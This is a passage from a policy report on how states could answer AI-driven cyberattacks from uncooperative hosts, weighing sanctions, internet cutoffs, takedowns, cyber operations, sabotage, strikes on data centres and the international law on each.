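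Sanctions may even encourage theft by cutting off other ways to earn foreign currency. After the freezes, the Binance hackers still had about $3.45 billion, more than four times the highest estimate of what North Korea's overseas workers earned in 2025. Sanctions also have little force as a warning to a government that can steal billions of dollars in 20 minutes. The day before the theft, the United States had sanctioned ten people and one entity over North Korea's IT-worker schemes, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

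The evidence on ransomware gangs is mixed. Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments passed $1 billion in 2023, the year after the REvil arrests, then fell by about a third in 2024. Police seized the servers of LockBit, a leading gang, early in 2024, and more victims were refusing to pay, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from sanctions.

Sanctions have a better record of **slowing** attackers down. After the United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, companies that negotiate ransoms refused to deal with it, because anyone who paid might break American law. The gang had to keep renaming its ransomware, and some of its members later switched to LockBit's, which many other criminals also used. These changes took time, and the gang lost some ransoms, but it kept attacking.

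How much victims can recover depends heavily on what the hackers take. Two months after the theft from Bybit, which lost mostly ether, the exchange's chief executive said that companies had frozen less than 4 per cent of the money and that investigators had lost track of about 28 per cent. Binance's much better figure came largely from stablecoins, which future thieves may avoid or convert faster.

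### Why penalties are slower than attacks

Most of the Binance theft took about 20 minutes, though the hackers had first targeted one of Binance's engineers in June. The table compares the response to the theft with the spread of a worm that starts on one machine the day of the theft and doubles the number of infected machines every day, assuming nobody cleans them.

| Days after the theft | Response | Machines the worm would have infected |
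|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies have frozen close to $3 billion | 2 |
| 2 | FBI blames North Korea | 4 |
| 14 | US Justice Department announces court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion | about 16,000 |
| 20 | Abu Dhabi court issues its freezing order | about 1 million |

These measures were fast by legal standards. Vasinskyi's sentence came almost three years after the Kaseya attack. Courts need evidence that the defendant can challenge, and all 27 EU governments normally have to agree before the EU sanctions anyone. Penalties then take effect gradually, as the target runs short of money, suppliers or places to travel.

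The token issuers could act within hours because they already had the technical power to freeze tokens and did not wait for a court. A coalition could arrange something similar with companies that rent out AI chips by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify suspending a customer. It could also draft sanctions and court applications before an attack, leaving only the names and addresses to fill in.

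Such preparation would help most while the attackers still depend on rented servers or hope to collect a ransom. A worm that already runs its own model on hijacked machines would keep spreading even after a bank froze its maker's account.

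## Cutting a state or a network off from the internet

If a coalition cannot reach the attackers or their money, it can still try to stop their traffic. It might disconnect only the servers they use, or try to disconnect the whole host state. Its success depends on how many network routes lead out of the country and who controls them.

### How a country reaches the internet

*How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben, 2022) counts more than 70,000 networks on the internet. Someone in the host state usually connects through a telephone company, which runs the local cables but needs other operators to reach the rest of the world. The company can pay a transit provider to carry its traffic there, and can also swap traffic directly with other networks at an internet exchange point, where many operators connect. The traffic leaves the country through cables on land or under the sea,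 or occasionally by satellite.

Every network also needs numerical addresses, which five regional registries allocate in blocks. Each operator sends its neighbours messages, called route announcements, listing the addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these on until routers around the world have a path to those addresses. If every neighbour ignores an operator's announcements, data from outside can no longer reach that operator's network, even though the cables still work.

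The domain name system translates the names people mostly use into numbers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the top-level endings, such as .ru for Russia. It sends changes to the American company Verisign, which maintains the master list, according to a discussion on NANOG (2024), a mailing list for network engineers.

| What the country needs | Who could withdraw it | What attackers could still do |
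|---|---|---|
| Access to the coalition's networks | Coalition governments, through their own operators | Attack through hijacked machines elsewhere |
| Transit and cables | Transit providers, cable owners, neighbouring states | Use any route that remains |
| Addresses | The regional registry | Keep using the old addresses |
| Names | ICANN and Verisign | Use numerical addresses or other endings |

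A government can block traffic at its own border without anyone else's consent by ordering its network operators to discard whatever comes from the host state's addresses. But the attack may arrive from addresses in other countries. When a flood of traffic hit North Korea in October 2026, much of it came from Vietnam and Venezuela, and Reuters' *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* reported that the data did not show who was behind it.

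If transit providers dropped the host state as a customer, its traffic to every country would be affected. The providers would have to agree to this, and they may answer to other governments.

Taking away a country's internet addresses has limited effect. An operator can keep using addresses after losing the right to them, according to *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022), a statement by internet engineers, members of the European Parliament and others. The registries' security records are a more powerful tool, because large networks use them to check route announcements and discard those that fail.

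North Korea lost much of its connection this way in March 2025, apparently by accident. A new record covered its addresses as one large block, but its internet provider was announcing them as four smaller ones. Many international carriers began rejecting the announcements within minutes, according to the Internet Society's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (2025). A registry could do the same on purpose. Groothuis and colleagues consider this precise and quick to reverse, but advise against it because operators who saw the records used as a weapon might stop relying on them. That would help criminals hijack addresses everywhere.

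### McColo and the return of spam

The best-measured disconnection was of a single company, McColo. It rented out servers in California but was controlled by people in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Its customers included the operators of six major botnets, who used its servers to send instructions to their hijacked machines. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of spammers, had warned about McColo for several years. McColo's two transit providers disconnected it on 11 November 2008, after seeing evidence that the Washington Post had collected.

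Spam fell immediately, by about 60 per cent according to Spamhaus and 70 per cent according to Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009). Some companies measured much smaller declines, probably because they counted spam only after their filters had discarded most of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found a clear drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider had sometimes rejected 900,000 emails a day to non-existent addresses, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000.

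McColo got back online through another carrier, Telia, for a few hours on 15 November, and the botnets started sending spam again until Telia cut McColo off. Some operators moved their control servers to Russia. Within two weeks, the Asprox and Rustock botnets had new control servers, while Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, still seemed to be inactive, according to eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) shows that total spam was back to its old level by the second half of March 2009.

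So disconnecting McColo reduced spam for about four months. Later disconnections had shorter effects. Spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in only two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). The difference may reflect how important each company was to spammers, but Google also saw signs after McColo's disconnection that spammers were building botnets that could better survive the loss of a host.

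### North Korea's few links

North Korea is probably the easiest state to disconnect. It has only one internet provider, Star Joint Venture. Aben's *The Internet in North Korea* found only 1,024 registered addresses in August 2015, all of which depended on the Chinese operator China Unicom.

North Korea gained a second route to the internet on 1 October 2017, through TransTeleCom, a subsidiary of Russia's railway operator. The timing may not have been a coincidence. According to 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017), the Washington Post had reported a day earlier that US Cyber Command was flooding the connections of North Korean military hackers, in an operation due to end that day. The Russian link was only a partial backup at first. By September 2019, the security company Recorded Future found, only one block, a quarter of the country's registered addresses,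 had ever used it. Since 2023, both carriers have also routed traffic to a secondary network based in the Philippines, according to Anews' *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline for over 24 hours* (2026).

North Korea has gone offline several times, but no published case involves a carrier deliberately cutting it off. In December 2014, shortly after the hack of Sony Pictures that the United States blamed on North Korea, the country's internet was down for 9 hours and 31 minutes (Kim, 2014, *North Korea's Internet Back After 'Hard' Crash*). Many people suspected American retaliation, but obscure hacking groups also claimed responsibility, and the Associated Press' *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties* (2014) found their claims hard to assess.

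A lone hacker probably caused two outages of North Korea's internet in January 2022. An American who calls himself P4x said he took the network down alone after North Korean spies targeted him, according to Phaup (2022). The second outage lasted about six hours, and a researcher told Smith (2022) that at its height no traffic could enter or leave the country. A third wave of attacks that month slowed the network but did not take it offline. NK News' *North Korea defends against third wave of cyberattacks* credited better defences.

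The flood of October 2026 caused intermittent outages over 32 hours and affected more than 40 official websites, despite the extra routes through Russia and the Philippines. An outage in June 2025 had also affected both the Chinese and Russian links, so researchers quoted in The Star's *Experts: Major web outage came from within* (2025) suspected a fault inside North Korea. Having several carriers can protect a country against the loss of one, but not against a failure in the network they all serve.

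These outages are poor evidence that disconnection stops North Korean hackers. Researchers measured whether outsiders could reach North Korea's websites and servers, not whether its attacks continued. Most of the sites that P4x took down served foreign audiences, as Martyn Williams of 38 North noted in Crossing Borders' *One American Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet for Revenge*. The Binance theft, which the FBI blames on North Korea, came nine days after the October 2026 outages began.

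An outage may also be only partial. During one in August 2015, 20 to 35 per cent of Aben's test queries still got answers from what appeared to be North Korean servers. He also found that two blocks of Chinese addresses went down in a similar pattern to North Korea's own during another outage that month. This proves little by itself, but the government would have reason to use connections that are not registered in its name. A coalition that blocked only North Korea's 1,024 registered addresses could miss those connections.

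### Why Russia stayed online in 2022

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke the domain endings .ru, .рф and .su. It also asked ICANN to shut down the servers in Russia that hold copies of the master list of names, and to have the certificates that let browsers confirm a Russian website is genuine cancelled. It separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russian addresses.

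ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Marby (2022) described ICANN as an independent technical organisation and told Ukraine that it had no authority to impose sanctions. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* said the request arguably misunderstood ICANN's powers. RIPE NCC also refused.

Groothuis and colleagues agreed that the Ukrainian measures would have done little to the Russian military, which is unlikely to depend on name servers outside its control. Removing .ru would mainly have hurt Russian-speaking civilians. Shutting down the copies of the master list would have achieved nothing, because anyone can make a new one.

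Some transit providers acted on their own. *Updated: Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) describes how the American company Cogent gave its Russian customers a day's notice and began to disconnect them on 4 March. The mobile operator VEON and TransTeleCom lost Cogent's service within minutes of the deadline, but the state telecom company Rostelecom and another mobile operator, MegaFon, still had it three days later. Rostelecom could also use Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Arelion and Lumen. Lumen, another large American provider, first stopped selling new services in Russia and then disconnected its network there, citing a greater security risk. It kept serving operators outside Russia that sent traffic into the country, according to the software company Noction.

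The London Internet Exchange dropped Rostelecom and MegaFon on 11 March. Aben followed a set of paths that had reached Russian networks through MegaFon's connection in London. About a quarter still went through MegaFon, and the rest moved to other carriers. He found no significant change in whether data arrived.

A wider study gave the same impression. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) compared routes at five large internet exchanges before the invasion and two months after it. The exchanges lost an average of 10.94 per cent of the Russian networks they could previously reach, but gained enough new ones that the total rose. The average loss for networks in Ukraine, where Russia was attacking power stations and cables, was 11.12 per cent.

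The withdrawals may still have slowed Russia's internet connections. Aben saw daily delays typical of congestion on Rostelecom and TransTeleCom. He noted that transit contracts usually run for a year, so some effects may have appeared after he took his measurements. But attackers can work over a slow connection, and two American companies could not cut Russia off because it had many other carriers.

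### How much of an attack a perfect cut removes

Let p be the share of the attacking machines that are in the host state. If a coalition could cut off that state completely, and the machines elsewhere continued on their own, then:

share of the attack left = 1 − p

The table applies this to a worm that has infected two million machines. The last column shows how soon the worm would regain its former size if infections outside the host state doubled every day and nobody removed them.

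| Share in the host state (p) | Machines cut off | Machines left | Time to regain two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 3.3 days |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 day |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2 minutes |

At p = 0.9, the cut removes most of the attack and gives defenders three days to fix machines. At p = 0.001, a coalition could make the diplomatic effort needed to disconnect a country and delay the worm by only two minutes. The lower value is more typical of a worm that has spread around the world. Even if every one of North Korea's 1,024 registered addresses had an infected machine behind it, those machines would be only about 0.05 per cent of two million infected machines.

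The number of machines can be misleading when some do more damage than others. Suppose the 2,000 machines in the last row are data-centre servers that each send 1,000 megabits of attack traffic a second, while each of the other 1,998,000 is a television box sending one megabit a second. The servers would produce half the traffic, so p would be 0.5 for a coalition trying to stop a flood, but it might still be close to 0.001 for one trying to stop a worm from spreading.

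A real cut would also let some traffic through. If the host state sends a share p of the attack traffic and the cut blocks a share c of that, it removes p × c of the attack. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the cut removes 45 per cent of the attack, while a complete cut would remove 90 per cent.

### When the operators must keep sending commands

The McColo case doesn't fit the first formula. Hardly any of the machines that sent the spam were in McColo's data centre, so p was close to zero, yet most spam stopped because the machines needed instructions from McColo's servers. About a week later, the security company FireEye had counted more than 450,000 of these machines trying and failing to reach those servers, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*.

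If d is the share of the machines outside the host state that stop when they receive no commands, then:

share of the attack left = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.65 (roughly the McColo figure), the coalition disconnects one machine in a thousand and about 35 per cent of the attack remains. An AI-driven worm that carries its own model needs no commands, so d is zero and 99.9 per cent of the attack continues after the same disconnection.

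Many AI attacks would fall between the two. If the model runs on chips in the host state and directs simple malware abroad, cutting the chips off from the internet stops the attack from adapting. But the model's instructions need very little bandwidth. At about four characters per token, the 860 agents that 16 chips could run would send about half a megabit a second in total, less than a typical video call. One satellite link could carry that, and North Korea used the satellite company Intelsat for about a year from 2012. Stolen files would need more bandwidth, but attackers can store them abroad.

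The operators can also prepare for a cut by keeping a second control server in another country, or by telling their agents to carry on if they lose contact. Before cutting the connection, a coalition should find out whether the malware has such an instruction, because the cut might also block a command to stop. Officials in the host state could then be unable to call off the attack from inside the country, even if they later decided to cooperate.

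### What a cut costs

Disconnecting a country mainly hurts people who had nothing to do with the attack. Its hospitals and businesses lose services hosted abroad, and dissidents lose their safest way to get information out. Groothuis and colleagues consider disconnecting a whole population disproportionate, partly because it leaves people with only the information their government chooses to provide.

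The harm would be smaller in North Korea, where Smith reports that only a small fraction of 1 per cent of the population is thought to have direct access to the global internet. But outside researchers would lose the state media websites they study. Intelligence agencies could lose more, since The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) noted that a complete cut would also close the route by which the United States could attack North Korea's network. Disconnecting a hosting company can also hinder police. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had disrupted investigations into its customers.

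**Neighbours and retaliation.** Cutting off one country can disrupt others, because countries often carry traffic for one another. VEON and TransTeleCom provide transit to Central Asia and Mongolia, so Cogent's withdrawal from Russia also affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Users in Kazakhstan depend heavily on VEON and MegaFon. If the coalition tried to isolate Russia, Russia could threaten to cut off countries like these, so they would have good reason to oppose the plan.

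Cutting a country off could also split the internet permanently. If ICANN removed a country's domain ending from the master list, Groothuis and colleagues expect that the country would quickly set up a rival list and that others would follow. The same name could then lead to different websites in different countries. Russia is already working on "scenarios for disconnecting access to the foreign segment of the internet", according to ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, which also found that Russia had more mobile internet shutdowns in 2025 than in any previous year. A government that is preparing to isolate its own people might welcome being cut off by other countries, because it could then blame them for the isolation.

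Attackers can also get around a cutoff by moving to another country. North Korean hackers already working in China and Russia do not need a connection from Pyongyang. A team that moved would lose its chips and some time, but it could download the same open-weight model anywhere.

### When a cut is worth most

Cutting off a state or network is most useful early in an attack, while most of the attacking machines or the only control servers are still in one place. The coalition also needs good evidence that they are there, and a short list of carriers that will all agree to the cut.

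The coalition can usually cut off a target much smaller than a country. If the police in the earlier hospital example ignored the notice, the coalition could ask the data centre's transit provider to discard traffic to and from the 16 chips and leave the rest of the country online. If the agent had no backup server, this could protect many of the 15 hospitals it attacked after the notice.

Groothuis and colleagues similarly propose that a group of internet experts publish lists of addresses and domain names to block, which network operators could choose to follow. Operators already use such lists against spammers, and they can remove an entry as soon as the problem is over. But an operator that profits from the attackers' business can ignore the list.

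A coalition trying to cut off a small state often has few carriers to persuade. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) studied 75 countries that rely mainly on paid transit. In 34 of them, a single network could observe or tamper with traffic to more than 40 per cent of the country's addresses. Many of the most influential networks belonged to undersea cable operators or state-owned companies. A cable operator based in a coalition country might cooperate, but the host state's own telecom company probably would not if the government were protecting the attackers. The figures are from 2020 and may miss backup routes that operators use only when the main one fails.

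The more carriers connect a country to the internet, the less likely they are all to agree to cut it off. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, two carriers would both agree 64 per cent of the time, but ten would all agree only 11 per cent of the time. In practice, their decisions are rarely independent, because a government can order all the carriers it regulates to cut the country off, and a rival government can forbid its own carriers to take part.

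Either China or Russia could prevent North Korea from being cut off by keeping its own link to the country open. If China Unicom dropped North Korea and TransTeleCom did not, the hackers would probably lose some capacity but could still send commands. If both dropped it, a satellite company or the network in the Philippines might still keep it connected. A coalition has even less chance of isolating Russia, because Vodafone, Arelion and many others would have to join Cogent and Lumen in cutting it off, and so would carriers in countries that never agreed to the policy.

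A hosting company that has been cut off might get back online through a provider that doesn't know about the dispute. McColo briefly came back online in 2008 through a small bandwidth reseller that, Spamhaus assumed, had not heard about the dispute.

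## Disrupting the attackers' systems by cyber operation or force

A hosting company that loses its internet connection can resume business once it finds another carrier, because its machines still work. A coalition may therefore want to disable the machines. Police can seize the attackers' servers, and military hackers can break into them without the host state's help. Spies can sabotage an AI project before it produces anything dangerous. In the most extreme case, armed forces can bomb the data centre.

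| Option | What it hits | Access it needs | How long it has worked | How it can spread or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police takedown | Servers, website names, infected machines | Court orders and police in the countries where the servers are | Usually weeks or months | Little, if those countries agree |
| Military cyber operation | Attackers' servers and accounts | A secret way in, prepared beforehand | Weeks, unless the attackers fear exposure | The host state may call it an attack |
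| Sabotage of a project | Equipment, training runs | Insiders or years of spying | Months | Malware can escape, and the target may retaliate |
| Physical strike | Buildings, chips, people | An exact location, and drones or missiles | Permanent for the building, short for work with a copy elsewhere | War, harm to other tenants |

### Police takedowns

Emotet was a botnet of more than 1.5 million machines, and its operators sold ransomware gangs and other criminals access to it. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In April they removed the malware from infected computers worldwide. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as wiping out the entire botnet.

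Emotet came back in November 2021, almost ten months after police seized its servers. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point soon measured Emotet's activity at no less than half its earlier level. Its campaigns continued until April 2023, when they stopped abruptly, according to *Research follows comeback of infamous botnet Emotet* (Williams, 2023).

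Police could remove Emotet from infected machines remotely because it took commands from servers they had seized. They could not do this with an AI-driven worm that carried its own model and took no outside commands.

The operation against LockBit had a more lasting effect. The gang supplied ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners took over its servers and the site where it published stolen files. They used the site to expose affiliates and to show that LockBit had broken its promises to keep affiliates anonymous and to delete stolen files. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) attributes much of the success to this attack on the gang's reputation.

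By May 2024, LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain by 73 per cent, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The agency was judging its own work, and Smeets, MacColl and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* against equating publicity with impact. But later evidence supports the agency's account. LockBit listed more than 110 victims in December 2025, apparently to show that it had recovered, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware* (2026) found that only 48 were new.

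Other gangs took over the business. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that LockBit dropped out of the ten most active gangs in 2025, while the total number of attacks rose 50 per cent to 7,874. When RansomHub, another leading gang, shut down in April 2025, its affiliates joined competitors and attacks returned to their earlier level within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity never dies, it multiplies* (2026). Damaging a gang's reputation works because the gang needs partners who trust it, but a government's own hackers don't depend on such partners.

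The most careful measurements concern "booters", websites that let customers flood a target with traffic for a few dollars. The FBI seized 49 of their domain names in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites returned, typically within a day. The new sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the old ones, and the worldwide volume of flood attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent. But the volume recovered within about six weeks, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 hardly affected it. An earlier study of botnets, *Marked for Disruption* (2021), also found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though the effects of those that included seizures lasted longest.

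If a takedown reduces attacks by 30 per cent for six weeks, it prevents about 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks. Police would need nearly nine such operations a year to maintain the reduction, and each would have to work as well as the first.

A takedown can succeed without help from the state that shelters the criminals if their servers are elsewhere. If the servers are in that state, foreign police can reach them only by hacking. RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* notes that a friendly government might forgive police who accidentally took one of its servers offline, but a hostile one might not distinguish the police from soldiers.

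### Military cyber operations

In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked TrickBot, a botnet that officials feared criminals would use to spread ransomware during the presidential election. Microsoft and several other companies attacked it at about the same time. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) reports that Microsoft disabled 120 of the 128 control servers it had identified.

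Cyber Command expected TrickBot's operators to rebuild and wanted only a temporary disruption, according to CyberScoop. They did rebuild, and Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over the next 11 months. TrickBot was the most common malware in three of those months. The election passed without a major ransomware attack on voting systems, but nobody knows whether one would have happened without the disruption. The security firm Intel 471 had warned that TrickBot was unlikely to shut down without successful police action, because its operators could build a new botnet even if somebody cleaned every infected machine.

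Fear of being identified can stop attackers even when losing their servers does not. When Cyber Command disrupted REvil in October 2021, the ransomware gang at first kept working with its affiliates. A day later, its members found traces of an earlier break-in from July and realised that the intruders might know who they were. They shut down at once, according to Lawfare's *REvil Is Down—For Now*, which concludes that the military operation would not have been enough by itself. The gang's members had reason to fear exposure even in Russia, which arrested several of them three months later, whereas North Korea's hackers have no such reason while they work for the state.

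Before a military cyber operation, spies usually have to find a way into the attackers' systems. Using that access often reveals it, so the coalition may lose a source of intelligence just when it needs to know what the attackers will do next. The attackers may also keep their servers in other countries. When Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, some of the material was on servers in allied countries, and American officials argued over whether to warn those governments first.

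The Carnegie Endowment (2024) prefers that police carry out most disruption operations because police operations are usually more open and easier to hold to account. It also fears that using armed forces against foreign criminals would set a precedent that increases aggression between states. But in a state that shelters attackers, police may lack both permission to act and the means to reach the attackers' systems.

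If the attackers run a downloaded model on their own chips, a cyber operation could wipe their machines, but they could reload the model from a backup. The coalition would gain a few days to fix vulnerable computers. It might gain more time if it could also tell the host state's police who the attackers were, and the police were willing to act.

### Stuxnet and the sabotage of protected projects

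Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of one government sabotaging another's protected project. It damaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant while showing staff normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it.

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so the Stuxnet worm had to enter on equipment that people carried in. Its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery, which took years to gather.

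The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Analysts still disagree about whether the worm delayed the programme by one to two years or hardly at all.

Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers outside the Natanz plant. It did them little harm because its makers had designed it to act only on equipment arranged like the plant's. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with flooding US banks with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts saw those attacks as retaliation.

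A saboteur could do the most damage to an AI project while it is training a model, because a ruined training run can waste months of computing. After training, the owner can store copies of the model's weights on a few disks and hide them elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore more promising against a state building its own frontier model than against one that has downloaded someone else's.

### Strikes on hackers and data centres

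On 5 May 2019, Israel's military said it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. By that account, Israel did not need the strike to stop the cyberattack. The military released little evidence about the cyberattack or the people in the building. In February 2020 it accused Hamas of hacking soldiers' phones through fake profiles of young women, so any effect the strike had on the group's hacking lasted less than a year.

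Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the case is poor evidence that a government would bomb hackers in a country it was at peace with.

In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were the first deliberate attacks on commercial data centres, according to The Intercept (2026). Amazon divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once and disrupted several banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service.

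AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, but in April the disruption of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. Iran attacked a data centre there again in July. On 15 September, Amazon admitted that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

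Iran has suffered such attacks too. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked by early August, one of them in Iran. In April, Iranian media reported that a US-Israeli strike had hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which they said supported the country's AI platform. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) mentions no casualties. None of these reports shows how much the strike slowed Iran's AI work.

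These attacks show that drones can permanently destroy a data centre, even one owned by a company as rich as Amazon. But customers with a copy elsewhere can keep working, and attackers who use a published model always have a copy elsewhere. They would lose the chips, the time spent setting up again and any stolen files they had not copied.

The other tenants may lose much more. In the hospital example, the building with the 16 chips might also hold a bank's records or another hospital's. Even in wartime, an attacker may hit only military targets and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. Iran justified its strikes by saying that Amazon serves the US military. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that a data centre can hold both military and commercial data, and nobody can tell from the outside what it holds.

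### Legal grounds for acting without consent

If the host state agrees, foreign technicians can enter the data centre and switch off the servers. Without its consent, the coalition needs a legal justification to hack the servers, since many governments regard this as a violation of sovereignty. It needs a much stronger justification to use force.

**Countermeasures** are acts that would normally break a duty to another state but are lawful because they respond to that state's own breach. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* illustrates them with a cyberattack on an airport that kills many people. The victim state traces the attack to another country, whose government ignores a request to shut down the servers involved. A week later, the victim state floods hundreds of that government's servers with traffic.

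Such a response is lawful only if the host state has broken a rule of international law. The victim must normally call on the host state to stop before acting, though several governments would skip this warning if it would ruin the operation. The victim may act only to make the host state comply, not to punish it, and must stop once it complies. The response must also be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

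The traffic floods in this example are easy to reverse, but they also cut off electronic prescriptions and tax returns. CCDCOE treats this harm to unrelated services as a reason to consider the floods disproportionate. Disabling only the attackers' servers would be easier to justify. A countermeasure may not involve force, so a missile strike could never qualify as one.

The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, which also makes it harder for a coalition to act. Estonia believes that other states may take countermeasures to help the injured state, but France rejects this, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. A small country whose hospitals were under attack might therefore have to run the operation itself or rely on allies who accept Estonia's view.

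A state can plead **necessity** even if the host state has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state may break a duty if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and it cannot use this defence if it helped to cause the danger. Necessity could excuse breaking into a server to stop a fast-moving worm before anyone knew who had launched it. The defence would be much harder to invoke if the host state's police had offered to shut the server down that afternoon. Governments that accept the defence in cyberspace, including Germany and the Netherlands, treat it as exceptional.

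**Self-defence** is the usual justification for force. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises this right when an armed attack occurs. The ICJ held in its Nicaragua judgment that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Many governments would count a cyberattack if its scale and effects matched those of a conventional armed attack, for example if it killed many people. Stealing money from a bank would not qualify. The response must also be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately.

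The law is least settled when a private group carries out the attack from a state that did not send it. The United States, Britain, Turkey and several others hold that a victim may use force on that state's territory if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on this argument when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent.

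Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine say a victim state cannot be expected to endure armed attacks just because the host state is weak or obstructive. Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, reply that states should read Article 51 narrowly because it is an exception to the ban on force. They also point out that the state using force decides for itself whether the host state is unwilling. The ICJ has never endorsed the doctrine.

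**Security Council action** could make all these arguments unnecessary. If the Council finds a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order sanctions and the interruption of communications, which could include internet links. Article 42 lets it authorise force. Such a decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could veto action against North Korea. Russia could also veto action against itself, because the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to these decisions.

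### When the host state only ignored a notice

In one version of the hospital example, a gang ran the AI agent and the host state's police ignored the notice. The government may then be responsible only for failing to exercise due diligence, which limits what the victim may do in response.

| Legal basis | Is it open to the victim? |
|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting aid | Yes |
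| Countermeasures | Yes, if due diligence is a binding duty and the police are still doing nothing |
| Necessity | Only if breaking into the servers is the last way to avert grave danger |
| Self-defence | Only if the attack is as grave as an armed attack and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine is valid |
| Security Council action | Yes, if no permanent member vetoes it |

Britain and Israel, which deny that this duty is binding, could not easily justify countermeasures. France and Germany could, but they would have to stop once the police shut down the cluster, even if the gang was still free.

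Encrypting the records of 40 hospitals would probably not count as an armed attack unless it caused deaths or physical damage on a large scale. If it did count as one, a government that accepted the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would still have to show that nothing milder would work. That would be difficult here, since the data centre's transit provider could cut off 16 chips in minutes. The most defensible operation without the host state's consent would be to disable the gang's servers remotely, leave the building's other tenants alone and tell the host state about the operation as soon as it was safe.

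### The proposal for mutual sabotage

All the operations so far respond to an attack or a weapons programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to discourage states from building the most dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

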